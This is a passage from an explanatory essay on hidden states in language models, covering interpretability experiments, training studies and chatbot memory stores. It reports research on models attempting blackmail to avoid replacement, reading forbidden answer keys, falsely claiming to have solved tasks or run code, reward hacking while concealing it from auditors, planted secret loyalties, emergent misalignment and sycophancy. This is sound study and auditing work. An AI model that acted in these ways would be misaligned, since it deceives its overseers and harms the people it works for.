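The same experiments show that a concept can appear in the lens during a task without affecting the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model eight passages in various languages and replaced the language's name in the J-space with another. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" for a Spanish passage, the model said that the language was French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had appeared in the lens about equally often in all of these tasks.

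Something similar happened when researchers made the model begin its reply by choosing an option it had previously rejected, in questions such as whether animal welfare matters more than cheap food. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, yet in 88% of cases the model still argued for the option it had been given, so a monitor that predicted a change of mind from "BUT" would usually have been wrong.

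Most of what a probe could read may also have little effect on what the model reports. The researchers made a vector for each of many concepts from the activations after prompts such as "Tell me about lightning", then split each vector into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variation. Swapping it for another concept's J-space part put that other concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

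Removing a concept tests whether ordinary behaviour depends on it. In a simulated office, Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to prevent its own replacement, but it did so in none of 180 runs. After the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. So recognising the situation as artificial had been one reason it hadn't attempted blackmail. This recognition often appeared in the model's written reasoning, which explicitly described the scenario as a test in 71% of runs without the intervention and 3% with it. Some of the effect may therefore have come through the written reasoning.

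### A thought that is in no text

A researcher can add a vector to the activations to create a state that the text doesn't determine. In Anthropic's introspection experiment, researchers told the model in a prompt that someone might have placed a thought in its activations, and asked what it noticed. Gurnee and colleagues supplied the start of a reply in which the model claimed to have detected one, and recorded the model's next word.

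With nothing added, the most likely word was "elephant", which the lens had already shown at a comma in the user's message. When the researchers added the direction for "lightning" throughout the user's message, the model named lightning instead, and it didn't say the word before the point in its reply where it named the thought. They repeated this with 100 concepts, and the model named the added concept in most trials. Because the reply already claimed that there was a thought, the experiment tests whether a model can identify an added concept, but provides little evidence about whether it would notice one without help.

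The experiment shows a hidden state that no transcript contains. The text was the same whether or not the researchers added a concept to the model's activations, but the later answer differed. They changed activations only in the user's message, so the change could affect the reply only through attention to those positions. In ordinary software, the cached keys and values for that message would carry the change. To check this route, the researchers switched off the 1% of attention heads (the separate units that carry out attention within a layer) that were best at passing on J-space content. The rate at which the model named the added concept fell from 54% to 9%, while switching off the same number of random heads did not reduce it.

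In normal use nobody adds such a vector, and running the same text again without it would remove the state.

### How long a representation lasts

Gurnee and colleagues measured how long concepts stay in the J-space by giving the model lists of 80 words. After each word, they checked which of the listed words were among the lens's top 25 in any of the middle layers. With unrelated words, only about six of those already read were present at a time, and one or two in any single layer. When the words all belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly the whole list appeared after the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. The model was therefore representing the category rather than remembering each item.

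Other lists changed category every 20 words. The old category disappeared within a few words of a change. Individual words could remain present long after the model had read them if the category stayed the same. Whether a concept disappears therefore seems to depend more on new content than on how many tokens have passed.

When a concept disappears from the current position, the cached results from earlier positions remain, and attention can retrieve them when a later question makes them relevant. The researchers point out that the network therefore has less need to carry a state forward from token to token. Even if a representation is active at only a few positions, the information it contained remains accessible for as long as the software keeps the cache.

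### Comparisons with the brain

Anthropic's experiments drew on global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace shared by many specialised processes in the brain. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, compare it with the J-space. They see close parallels, including that the J-space's contents are available for report and flexible reasoning, while routine processing continues without it.

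Two of the differences they describe between the brain and Claude matter for hidden states. Loops of activity in the brain keep a thought in the workspace without new input, while a transformer only reacts to its input, although its own output can serve as the next input. Claude also has no lasting memory of events, because a conversation doesn't change its connections.

The commentary grew out of discussions with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic in May and June 2026, and his team answered some of its criticisms with new experiments. Dehaene and Naccache had objected that nobody had shown "ignition", the sudden all-or-nothing entry of one content into the workspace. The team blended the token vectors of two countries in varying proportions and inserted the blend into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the proportions.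 From a little over a third of the way through the network, they jumped to the pattern for one country or the other. A network can therefore select one of two options before any sampling, but the selection still follows from its input.

Dehaene and Naccache also proposed a test based on trace conditioning, in which an animal must connect a signal with an outcome that comes a second or two after the signal ends. In the version for Claude, the first word of a sequence predicts the last (if "violin" comes first, "river" comes last), with other words in between. According to Dehaene and Naccache, preliminary results indicate that removing J-space content impairs the prediction when there is a gap but not when the two words are adjacent. Unlike the animal, which must retain some trace of the signal during the gap, Claude still has "violin" in its context, so the impairment may reflect a failure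 to retrieve or use the word rather than the loss of a trace.

Anthropic invited the commentary and published it in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The collection also includes a contribution by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who independently replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights. The replication matters because outside researchers can't inspect Claude's activations.

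### Emotion-like representations

An assistant's activations may contain something like worry or sadness, which users might expect to last through a conversation as a mood does. According to Gurnee and colleagues, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew et al., 2026) found that the same directions encode an emotion whether it belongs to the user, a character in a story or the assistant. Detecting sadness in the activations therefore doesn't show that the assistant is in a sad state, since it may only be processing a sad story.

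Some readings seem to reflect the assistant's own response. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model nine messages in which a user mentioned a recent death while asking a practical question, such as how to preserve a relative's letters. Words like "sorry" and "grief" ranked near the top of the lens's output while the model was still reading the message. The effect was weaker in the base model, the version before Anthropic trained it to act as an assistant.

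In another experiment, the prompt listed the model's earlier choices between A and B, ending with A. It also stated that the latest result had made the model either happy or sad, and instructed it to choose again. The lens showed "repeat" after the happy version and "switch" after the sad one. Swapping "repeat" and "switch" inside the network reversed the choice in both directions. The swap changed the plan rather than the emotion, which was in the context because the prompt had stated it.

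An ordinary transformer computes new activations at each position and has no separate emotional variable that passes from one token to the next. An emotion could still appear throughout a conversation in two ways. The network might evaluate a sad passage again at each position, or it might evaluate it once and copy the result forward through attention. A researcher could tell these apart by removing the emotion's direction only at the positions where it first appears. If the emotion returned at full strength later, the network would be recomputing it from the words. If it stayed weak, the later readings had depended on the first one. The "lightning" experiment shows that attention can transmit such a result when someone adds it artificially. In either case, deleting the sad passage and recomputing the cache should remove the effect, unless the model's own replies had already repeated it.

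### Why guessing games still fail

Claude Sonnet 4.5 can represent an orange while copying a sentence about a painting. It was also one of the assistants that replied, when Baldelli and colleagues pressed them, that they had no stored word. These results are compatible because the tasks differ. In the copying task, the instruction named the category, remained in the context, and applied to every word the model copied. A Hangman player has to pick one word that nothing in the conversation specifies, then use that same word to answer each new question.

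When the network outputs a statement that it has chosen a word, it may well favour a particular word, as it favoured "fight" at the start of a line. The weights and text would determine that word. But the network computes each answer at new positions in the text, where it has to retrieve the earlier result or arrive at the same word again. With a different question in the context, it may arrive at a different word.

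Retrieval could also come too late, because attention in any layer can use only what earlier layers have already computed. Suppose "planet" is first represented in layer 60 of an 80-layer network. Later tokens can use it only in the last 20 layers, which also have to work out whether it contains an A and turn the result into "yes" or "no". If the word is written in the context, it is available from the first layer. This would help explain why a stated choice is so much more reliable than an unstated one, but none of these experiments tests it.

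A choice made in private reasoning can also disappear between turns, as GALAXY did when the software dropped the reasoning that contained it.

The methods described here could settle the question. After a model writes that it has chosen a word, a researcher could read the leading candidate from its activations at that point and replace it there with another word before asking about letters. If the answers fit the new word, the model had committed to a word. If the lens showed a clear candidate but replacing it changed none of the answers, the model had probably represented a word without using it.

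## Training experiments on states stored in the weights

A model can pick "planet" in game after game without any record of its earlier picks, because training can make one word the likely choice in every new session. Fixed weights hold only a rule that turns each context into a distribution over outputs, but this rule can look like a state that changes with events.

### A fixed rule that looks like a changing state

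Suppose training has given the database assistant this probability of asking for confirmation:

P(confirm) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + b·n)))

Here n is the number of failures visible in the context, a sets the general tendency to ask, and b sets how strongly each failure affects that tendency. If a is −2 and b is 0.5, the assistant asks 12% of the time with no failures in view, 50% after four and 88% after eight. The user sees the assistant grow more cautious, although its weights don't change. The state is n, which is in the context, while a and b describe a disposition.

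Gemma, Google's family of open models, shows a similar pattern. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, gave models unsolvable number puzzles and rejected every answer. Another model rated the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10. Gemma 3 27B's average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth.

Training seems to have set this sensitivity. Before assistant training, models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families showed similar levels of distress when they continued the same texts. Assistant training raised the level in Gemma and lowered it in Qwen and OLMo. When Soligo and colleagues trained Gemma further on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated replies, the share of highly frustrated responses fell from 35% to 0.3%.

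The rule can also depend on text that the user never sees, such as the date in a system prompt. *Dating the Model* (2026) ran identical prompts with dates from throughout 2024 and reports that the date affects test results. According to *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026), different models are affected by different parts of the date. Users may not know that a date is there. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, found five models that gave the correct date when asked, although the message didn't contain it and the bill showed no extra input tokens. A model with fixed weights could therefore behave differently on Monday and Tuesday in conversations that look the same to the user.

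### The same history with different weights

In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) gave the original Gemma 3 27B and several fine-tuned versions identical conversations, so any difference larger than sampling noise had to come from the weights. Forked conversations instead keep the weights fixed and vary the text.

Each conversation contained seven rejections or seven neutral replies, followed by an opportunity to misbehave, for example by opening a forbidden answer key or falsely claiming to have solved a puzzle. The original model misbehaved in 49% of cases after neutral replies and 65% after rejections. Almost all of the increase came from reading the answer key.

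One fine-tuned version was trained on its own correct, neutrally worded mathematics solutions, along with examples of finding and fixing an error. Another was trained towards a joyful personality, and a third on documents that presented failure more favourably. The differences Jhaveri and colleagues report imply the following misbehaviour rates.

| Version | After neutral replies | After rejections |
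|---|---|---|
| Original | 49% | 65% |
| Neutral solutions and error checking | 31% | 48% |
| Joyful personality | 33% | 36% |
| Documents about failure | 29% | 26% |

Training on the neutral solutions lowered a in the formula but left b about the same, since rejection still added 17 points. The other two kinds of training removed most or all of the effect of rejection but also made the model worse at correcting errors. These two results come from one training run each, and the researchers added the comparison with neutral histories after seeing their data.

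It is less clear whether a single frustration-like variable connects the rejections to the misbehaviour. If one does, different measures of it should change together, which is the test Miller applied to thirst. But after a final neutral message, the frustration in Gemma's replies fell almost to zero while its self-reported negative feelings stayed high. A probe for frustration predicted misbehaviour, but adding a "desperation" direction to the activations did not increase misbehaviour. The added vectors were small, so this result is only weak evidence against a causal role.

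### Objectives that researchers plant

The researchers in these experiments knew which behaviour to measure, but an auditor often doesn't, and may not know which context brings it out. To test how well auditors do, researchers train a known tendency into a model and ask others to find it.

An early example is Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave a model a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training in ways its developers didn't intend. They then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. Asking the model directly did not reveal the objective, but sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into more readable features, could recover it.

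Testing one model with one objective reveals little about auditing in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. They taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, rather than a human team, questioned each model and submitted ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

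With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many varied openings, which the audited model then continued as plain text. Tools that read or changed activations helped with some models but did worse overall than the best prompting tools. Average success across all tools varied widely with the training method, from 51.3% for the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents, to 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession.

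One planted behaviour was to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. Ordinary questioning rarely revealed it, because the auditing agent had no reason to claim that it worked at Anthropic. But when the agent made the model write the user's messages, the model produced users who said they worked there. The weights had stored the trigger along with the response, and the agent could find the trigger without guessing it first.

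Another behaviour, called Increasing Pep, made the model much more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The model was applying a fixed rule to a longer and longer text, though an observer could easily mistake the result for a mood that builds up. Although summaries of test conversations described the rising enthusiasm directly, the agent mistook it for sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user.

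Auditors can also report hidden behaviours that don't exist. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an automated auditor read answers from a Llama model with no planted behaviour. It correctly reported no hidden behaviour in only 49% or 53% of cases, depending on the system prompt, and described one in the rest. A high detection rate therefore means little without the false-positive rate on models with no planted behaviour. Narrow planted behaviours can also be hard to find. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that audits by prompting missed a planted political loyalty unless the auditor knew whom it favoured, although checks of the training data did find the relevant examples.

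### Finding a behaviour by teaching it

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, look for a hidden behaviour by measuring how easily a model learns to show it openly. They train the model on blatant examples of the behaviour but let only a small random share of the trainable parameters change. They then compute

R = score with limited training / score with all parameters trained

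A model that already has the behaviour in some contexts should need fewer changes to show it everywhere, so its R should be higher. Psychologists reason similarly about savings, taking faster relearning as evidence of a memory trace.

In the first test, five models behaved badly only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review their answers. Ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish them from control models without the hidden behaviour. When 5% of the parameters were trained, each of the five learned its hidden behaviour more fully than its control did.

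A model might also learn some behaviours quickly because they are easy. To check this, Kane and colleagues trained the same model on other behaviours. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't run. A large search by other researchers had found prompts that bring this out, but none that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 10% of the parameters trained, the results for the three behaviours differed clearly. Even with 5%, R was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for the other two.

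This is good evidence that weights can contain a tendency that ordinary tests don't show. But the auditor still has to suspect the right behaviour, and the method doesn't reveal what triggers it. The method also worked poorly for laziness, which all five models struggled to learn when only a few parameters could change. Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that success with planted behaviours may not carry over to those that arise naturally.

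### Narrow training with broad effects

A developer can also change a model's general tendencies by accident. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The models then gave harmful advice, lied about facts and praised Nazis in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

Mixing good examples into the training data may narrow the contexts in which misalignment appears without removing it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. On standard questions, the rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When a system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string, the rates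 were 22.3% and 31.2% with only 20% insecure code.

A topic can have the same effect as a format. Another experiment trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish and included a poisonous ingredient. The rest were safe and contained no fish. The trained model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip and never to one who was bored on a road trip. A user whose conversation happened to turn to fishing might think something had upset the assistant.

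Researchers still disagree about how general emergent misalignment is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and larger models were more susceptible. They regard it as an avoidable result of training for too long. In their experiments with medical data, stopping training earlier prevented the spread to untruthful answers in 67% of cases.

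*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that the effect was sensitive to minor features of the data. A difference in response length largely explained why a few good examples at first seemed to realign the model almost immediately. After removing that difference, the researchers could make the model misaligned and aligned again repeatedly.

Changing a model's weights need not give it a single new personality. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), earlier work found that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control or violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice mostly give harmful recommendations. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports that narrowly fine-tuned models contradict themselves when researchers resample their answers. Because training changes the whole distribution of a model's answers, one shocking reply is weak evidence of how the model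 will answer otherwise.

Training on harmless data can also change a model. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites an experiment in which training on outdated bird names changed a model's apparent identity. It also cites the objection that developers don't normally train models on one narrow dataset. The results of Dubiński and colleagues partly answer this objection, because a minority of bad examples in their training mixtures was enough to create a conditional tendency.

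### Preferences that pass through numbers

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from training data that doesn't seem to mention it. Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference for an animal and had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered out any reference to the animal and trained a student model on the numbers, and the student came to prefer the same animal.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen when both start from the same weights θ. Suppose a small change d gave the teacher its preference. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the starting model's by about Jd, where J contains the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. If the student takes one small training step of size η to reduce its squared error, its weights move by ηJᵀJd. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

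d · ηJᵀJd = η|Jd|² ≥ 0

So the step can't move the student away from the teacher's change, even if the input has nothing to do with animals. This guarantee no longer holds if the student starts from different weights, because its derivatives then differ from the teacher's.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that shared starting weights are necessary because two unrelated networks would not connect the same slight bias in the numbers with the same trait. Tang, Anand and Paulo tested this with many pairs of small models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026). They counted the students that preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did. The first four rows of the table show results for Pythia models with 160 million parameters.

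| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The counts were far above chance in every row, so transfer doesn't require shared starting weights, although they make it much stronger. Transfer between unrelated models is possible, even though it isn't guaranteed.

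Part of the signal lies in how often each number occurs. When Tang and colleagues replaced each of the teacher's numbers with a random draw that preserved only these frequencies, 40% to 92% of the transfer between copies of the same model remained in Pythia, and 5% to 36% in the larger OLMo-1B models. Earlier work on chat models had found that similar changes removed most of the transfer. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes two other proposed explanations. One is that the signal lies in a few tokens on which teachers with different traits would disagree. The other is that the student learns a direction in its activations that matches the teacher's.

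*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) studied preferences among 30 colours and found that traits related to the teacher's could also become more likely in the student. A developer who checks only for the teacher's favourite colour could miss this change, and would not find it by reading the training data.

### What forty one-word answers reveal

Training also leaves preferences that nobody planted. Parikh asked 94 models for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a bird" or "Name a smell", usually eight times each. For each model and question, the profile is simply the number of times the model gave each answer. To identify an unknown model, Parikh adds up

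log[(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V)]

over its answers. Here n is how often a candidate gave that answer to that question, N is the number of answers in the candidate's profile for the question, and V is one more than the number of different answers across all the models. Suppose V is 20. A candidate that answered "petrichor" in five of six samples has a term of log(5.1/8), while one that never gave that answer has log(0.1/8). That single answer makes the first candidate 51 times as likely relative to the second.

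One answer to each of forty questions was enough to identify the right model 92.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% by chance. The preferences were also fairly stable, since 14 models that answered again weeks or months later had the same favourite answer on 89% of questions. A short system prompt lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 points, so the context affects these choices, but the model can usually still be identified.

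When a user asks a model to name any bird, training has largely fixed how likely each bird is, and sampling then draws one. Training fixes the whole distribution, not just the most likely answer. A method that used only each model's most frequent answers identified 76% of cases on a smaller set of questions, compared with 92% for the full counts. A user who gets the same word in two sessions therefore has little reason to think that the model remembered it. The choice of secret word in Hangman may be similarly constrained, as with the agent that always answers for "jazz".

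### When the weights change

A developer can change a model's weights between two sessions, and the change can be quite small. Zhang and colleagues describe editing methods that rewrite a single fact inside a network, and one method, MEMIT, that can rewrite tens of thousands of facts. Repeated edits can also alter behaviour the developer didn't mean to change.

Developers also retrain models on user feedback. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model became noticeably more sycophantic and that the company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI had made several changes at once, so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

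The cycle can be much faster. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (September 2025) describes how Cursor, which makes programming tools, trained a model that suggests code while a programmer types. The company trained it on whether programmers accepted the suggestions. Releasing a new version and collecting data for the next training step took about two hours.

An update like this reaches everyone who uses the new version. Suppose a programmer has rejected many suggestions and then starts to see fewer of them. Those rejections were a tiny part of the training data, though the programmer may think the tool has learned from them. If someone with a new account also gets fewer suggestions, the cause is common to all users. If not, the provider may be keeping notes or separate weights for each user, and emptying the memory store would help show which.

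Some methods, such as TTT-E2E, update the weights during use. The resulting change could be specific to one session, and clearing the text would not remove it.

Other changes can look like retraining. In a pilot for *The Date You Didn't Set*, upgrading the software library that ran the model altered 10 of 32 responses, although the weights, prompts and date were the same and the model always picked the most likely token. A provider can also serve a different model under the same name. Parikh tested 96 endpoints (specific providers' versions of a model) and found that 92 matched the advertised model. One advertised as Llama 4 Maverick answered like Google's Gemma 4, identified itself as Gemma 4 and billed for the number of tokens that Gemma 4 would use. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official release, but did not address the token counts.

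On the day of that audit, four of ten calls to Llama 4 Maverick that didn't specify a provider returned the same token counts as this endpoint. A user making such calls could have seen the assistant's character change from one message to the next and then change back. Retraining is unlikely to explain such a quick reversal.

Asking the same one-word questions in empty sessions every week would help detect a change of model. But a mismatch can occur even when the weights are the same. An endpoint for Kimi K2.5 matched the older Kimi K2, probably because the provider had turned off reasoning, and other K2.5 endpoints gave the same match when Parikh turned reasoning off. The method could also miss a small update, because it picks the nearest known model and the update might not change which birds and smells the model names as its favourites.

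## Deployed agents that keep notes or leave traces in their environment

If an assistant consistently behaves differently in a new session and the provider hasn't changed the model, something outside the model must have caused the difference. Often it is text from an earlier session. Many assistants now run as agents, meaning software calls the model repeatedly, carries out the actions it requests and returns the results. The same software can save text and return it to the model days later.

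### One note, from writing to reading

Suppose the database assistant's third change on Monday fails, and the error message enters the context. This failure can affect a session on Thursday through a note only if four things happen.

1. The model writes the note, for example "Confirm every database change first, because three failed on Monday." It produces this text in a format that the software recognises as a request to save something.
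2. The software copies the text to a file or database, which outlasts the session.
3. On Thursday, the software retrieves the note. It may add all saved notes to the prompt automatically, or it may wait for the model to request a search.
4. The note returns as tokens, which the network processes like any other text.

ChatGPT's first memory feature worked this way. In February 2024, the programmer Simon Willison got ChatGPT to print its system prompt, which described a tool called "bio". The model could send text to this tool, and that text would appear in its context in future conversations.

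The information can get lost on the way. The chance that Monday's failure affects Thursday's behaviour through the note is

P(written) × P(retrieved | written) × P(used | retrieved)

If these probabilities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the note makes a difference only 36% of the time. Someone who sees no effect on Thursday can't tell which step failed without reading both the store and the prompt. A note can also lose detail. "Be careful with the database" would keep the warning but not the reason, so the assistant couldn't tell from the note when the fault had been fixed.

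### Reasoning, notes, stores and leftovers

Text can survive from one call to the next in several ways, which differ in the text's purpose and in what removes it. Some companies now keep a model's private reasoning between turns, but only until the session ends.

Notes within a session are text that a model writes to use later in the same task, as the most successful Hangman agents did with their secret word. They can survive after the software trims the conversation around them. A memory store lasts even after the session ends.

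An agent also leaves behind things that nobody intended as memory, such as an error log or a renamed file. Neither starting a new session nor emptying the memory store would remove them.

The same text can move between these categories. An agent might write a to-do list in the project folder for use during one task and never delete it. In the next session, the agent opens the folder, reads the list and resumes the work. The list began as a note within a session and became a leftover that works like a memory store.

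### Models that manage their own notes

In an ordinary agent, the text only grows. If a(t) is the model's action at step t and o(t) is the result that comes back, the record s changes by

s(t+1) = s(t) ‖ (a(t), o(t))

where ‖ means that the software appends the new items to the old ones. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Pensieve Paradigm*, trained models called StateLM that can also delete earlier items, so the rule becomes

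s(t+1) = F(s(t), a(t), o(t))

This is close to the general update rule u(s, x, y), because the model's output can now remove part of the state as well as add to it.

StateLM reads part of a long document, writes the important facts in a notebook outside the context, and deletes the passage, which the software replaces with a short stub. It then reads another part and can retrieve its notes before answering. By then, the passage that determines the answer may no longer be in the context.

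To teach this behaviour, Liu and colleagues collected 3,300 example runs from Claude Opus 4.1. They discarded runs with wrong answers and runs that didn't delete text in time, then trained Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on the rest. They trained the two larger models further with rewards for correct answers. The general tendency to take notes is therefore stored in the weights, while the model's notes on a particular document are in the notebook.

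The table compares the 14-billion-parameter models with a much larger Qwen3 model that had the same tools and instructions but no special training. NovelQA has questions about whole novels, the chat-memory test has questions about long conversation histories, and BrowseComp-Plus has research questions that require searching many documents.

| Model | NovelQA | Chat memory | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
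| Qwen3-14B, plain | 77.9% | 54.1% | 5.5% |
| StateLM-14B, with both stages of training | 84.9% | 64.5% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3-235B with StateLM's tools | 80.7% | 67.0% | 55.3% |

StateLM achieved its results on the first two tests with a quarter of the plain model's context window. The large gap on BrowseComp-Plus doesn't measure the effect of notes alone, because the material for each question averaged 552,000 tokens, over four times what the plain model could take in at once, and StateLM also had a search tool. Before the reward training, the 14-billion-parameter version searched an average of 6.6 times per question and used its notebook 4.1 times.

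In another experiment, Liu and colleagues removed the search tool, hid one key sentence in a text of 32,000 to 2 million tokens, and asked the models for the value in that sentence. At 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, the plain 14-billion-parameter model and StateLM both scored 100%. At 2 million tokens, StateLM scored 83.9% and the plain model 1.7%. The plain model had received only the first 128,000 tokens, which usually didn't include the key sentence.

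Even here, the model may not have gotten the answer from the notebook. In this experiment, deleting one of the model's messages removed the tool call but kept the reasoning written with it. If that reasoning mentioned the value, the model could have read it there. To test which source the model used, a researcher could blank the notebook just before the final answer in some runs and delete the reasoning in others.

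Tools alone didn't help the small models much. When Liu and colleagues gave the untrained Qwen3-14B all of StateLM's tools and detailed instructions, it correctly answered at most 30% of the questions about long documents, often because it let the context overflow. The larger Qwen3-235B managed with instructions alone.

Notes can also omit information needed to answer a later question. ReadAgent, an earlier method that compresses a text into short summaries and looks up the original when necessary, scored 14.6% on the chat-memory test with a 14-billion-parameter model. The plain Qwen3-14B did far better without notes, although it had a larger context window. StateLM was relatively weak on questions about users' preferences. Liu and colleagues think this is probably because it searches by keyword, which can miss something a user only implied.

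### What ChatGPT keeps between sessions

Commercial assistants have memory stores that most users never see in full. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected services such as Gmail. It doesn't search the user's history for every reply, so a stored fact may affect one answer and not the next.

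OpenAI keeps saved memories as separate items until the user deletes them, but details drawn from past chats can change over time. In June 2026, OpenAI began introducing "dreaming", a system that maintains a broader summary in the background. According to the technology news site Thurrott, OpenAI said the old list of saved memories often became stale and could contradict itself. The new system can change the assistant's stored information between sessions even if the user has edited nothing.

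Users can read and correct the summary, and a list of sources may appear below a reply. OpenAI acknowledges that the summary omits some details and that the sources may not include everything that shaped a response. So a user who finds nothing about database failures in either place can't conclude that no record of them exists.

Deleting a record can be equally incomplete, because a memory saved from a chat can remain after the user deletes the chat. OpenAI advises users who want to remove a saved fact to delete both the memory and the original chat, along with any copies in files or connected apps. The "Don't mention this again" option makes the assistant less likely to bring something up but leaves the source in place.

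For an experiment, the closest thing to an empty start is a temporary chat with the "Unpersonalized" setting, and opening a regular new chat isn't enough. The temporary chat doesn't use or update memories with this setting, although OpenAI reserves the right to use limited context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

Information that ChatGPT stores can also affect model weights, because OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user turns this off.

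### What Claude keeps, and how users see it

Anthropic turns Claude's memory on by default for personal plans. In August 2026 it merged the memory for ordinary chats with the one for Cowork, a product for longer tasks (*Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*). Anthropic says users can see everything Claude remembers, topic by topic, and edit or delete it. By default, Claude doesn't store sensitive subjects such as health or beliefs.

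Claude can also search a user's earlier conversations, a function separate from memory that Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes. A new session can therefore reach information that the memory page doesn't show. Claude keeps a separate memory within a project, so the same question can get a different answer inside and outside it. According to Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory*, users can pause or reset the memory, and Claude starts from scratch after a reset.

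How the software retrieves a record affects how hidden the record is. In September 2025, Willison contrasted ChatGPT, which inserted details of earlier conversations automatically, with the version of Claude he was using, which searched old chats only through tool calls that the user could see. He preferred the second arrangement because he often opened a new chat to escape a conversation that had gone wrong, and automatic memory might have brought that conversation back. The programmer Shlok Khemani found that ChatGPT's record of recent chats contained the user's messages but not the assistant's replies, which partly reassured Willison. In such a system, the user's complaints about failures in an earlier session could still reach a later one.

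A company may also have reasons to hide the record. Willison quotes Mikhail Parakhin on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Its developers had planned to let users see and edit their profiles, but hid them after users objected to descriptions such as having narcissistic tendencies.

There is less public evidence about how much these stores change behaviour. OpenAI reported that memory sometimes worsened the sycophancy of its April 2025 GPT-4o update, but said it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly. More recently, *Hidden in Memory* reported that a stored entry can lie dormant and then affect later conversations.

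One model can use memories that another model stored. Anthropic offers a prompt that users can give another company's assistant to get a list of everything it has stored about them. They can then paste the list, which includes only what that assistant reports, into Claude. Claude may begin to behave as if it had known them for months, although its weights contain nothing about them and the conversations took place with a different model.

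### A slime mould in a trap

Unlike a saved note, a trace can be useful without software designed to preserve it. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single giant cell without a brain, leaves a mat of translucent slime behind as it crawls in search of food. In *Slime mold uses an externalized spatial “memory” to navigate in complex environments*, Reid, Latty and colleagues (2012) tested whether the mould uses this slime to recognise where it has been.

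The first experiment used a Y-shaped maze with identical food at the end of each arm. When slime covered one arm, 39 of 40 moulds took the clean arm. When slime covered both, the moulds crawled over it and showed no preference, so slime doesn't simply stop them from moving.

In the main experiment, a U-shaped barrier stood between the mould and a well of glucose. The glucose spread through the agar jelly under the barrier and attracted the mould into the closed end of the U, where it could get no closer. To escape, it had to move away from the food for a while. A mould that only follows the strongest smell would stay there, but one that avoids its own slime would gradually run out of new places to go inside the U.

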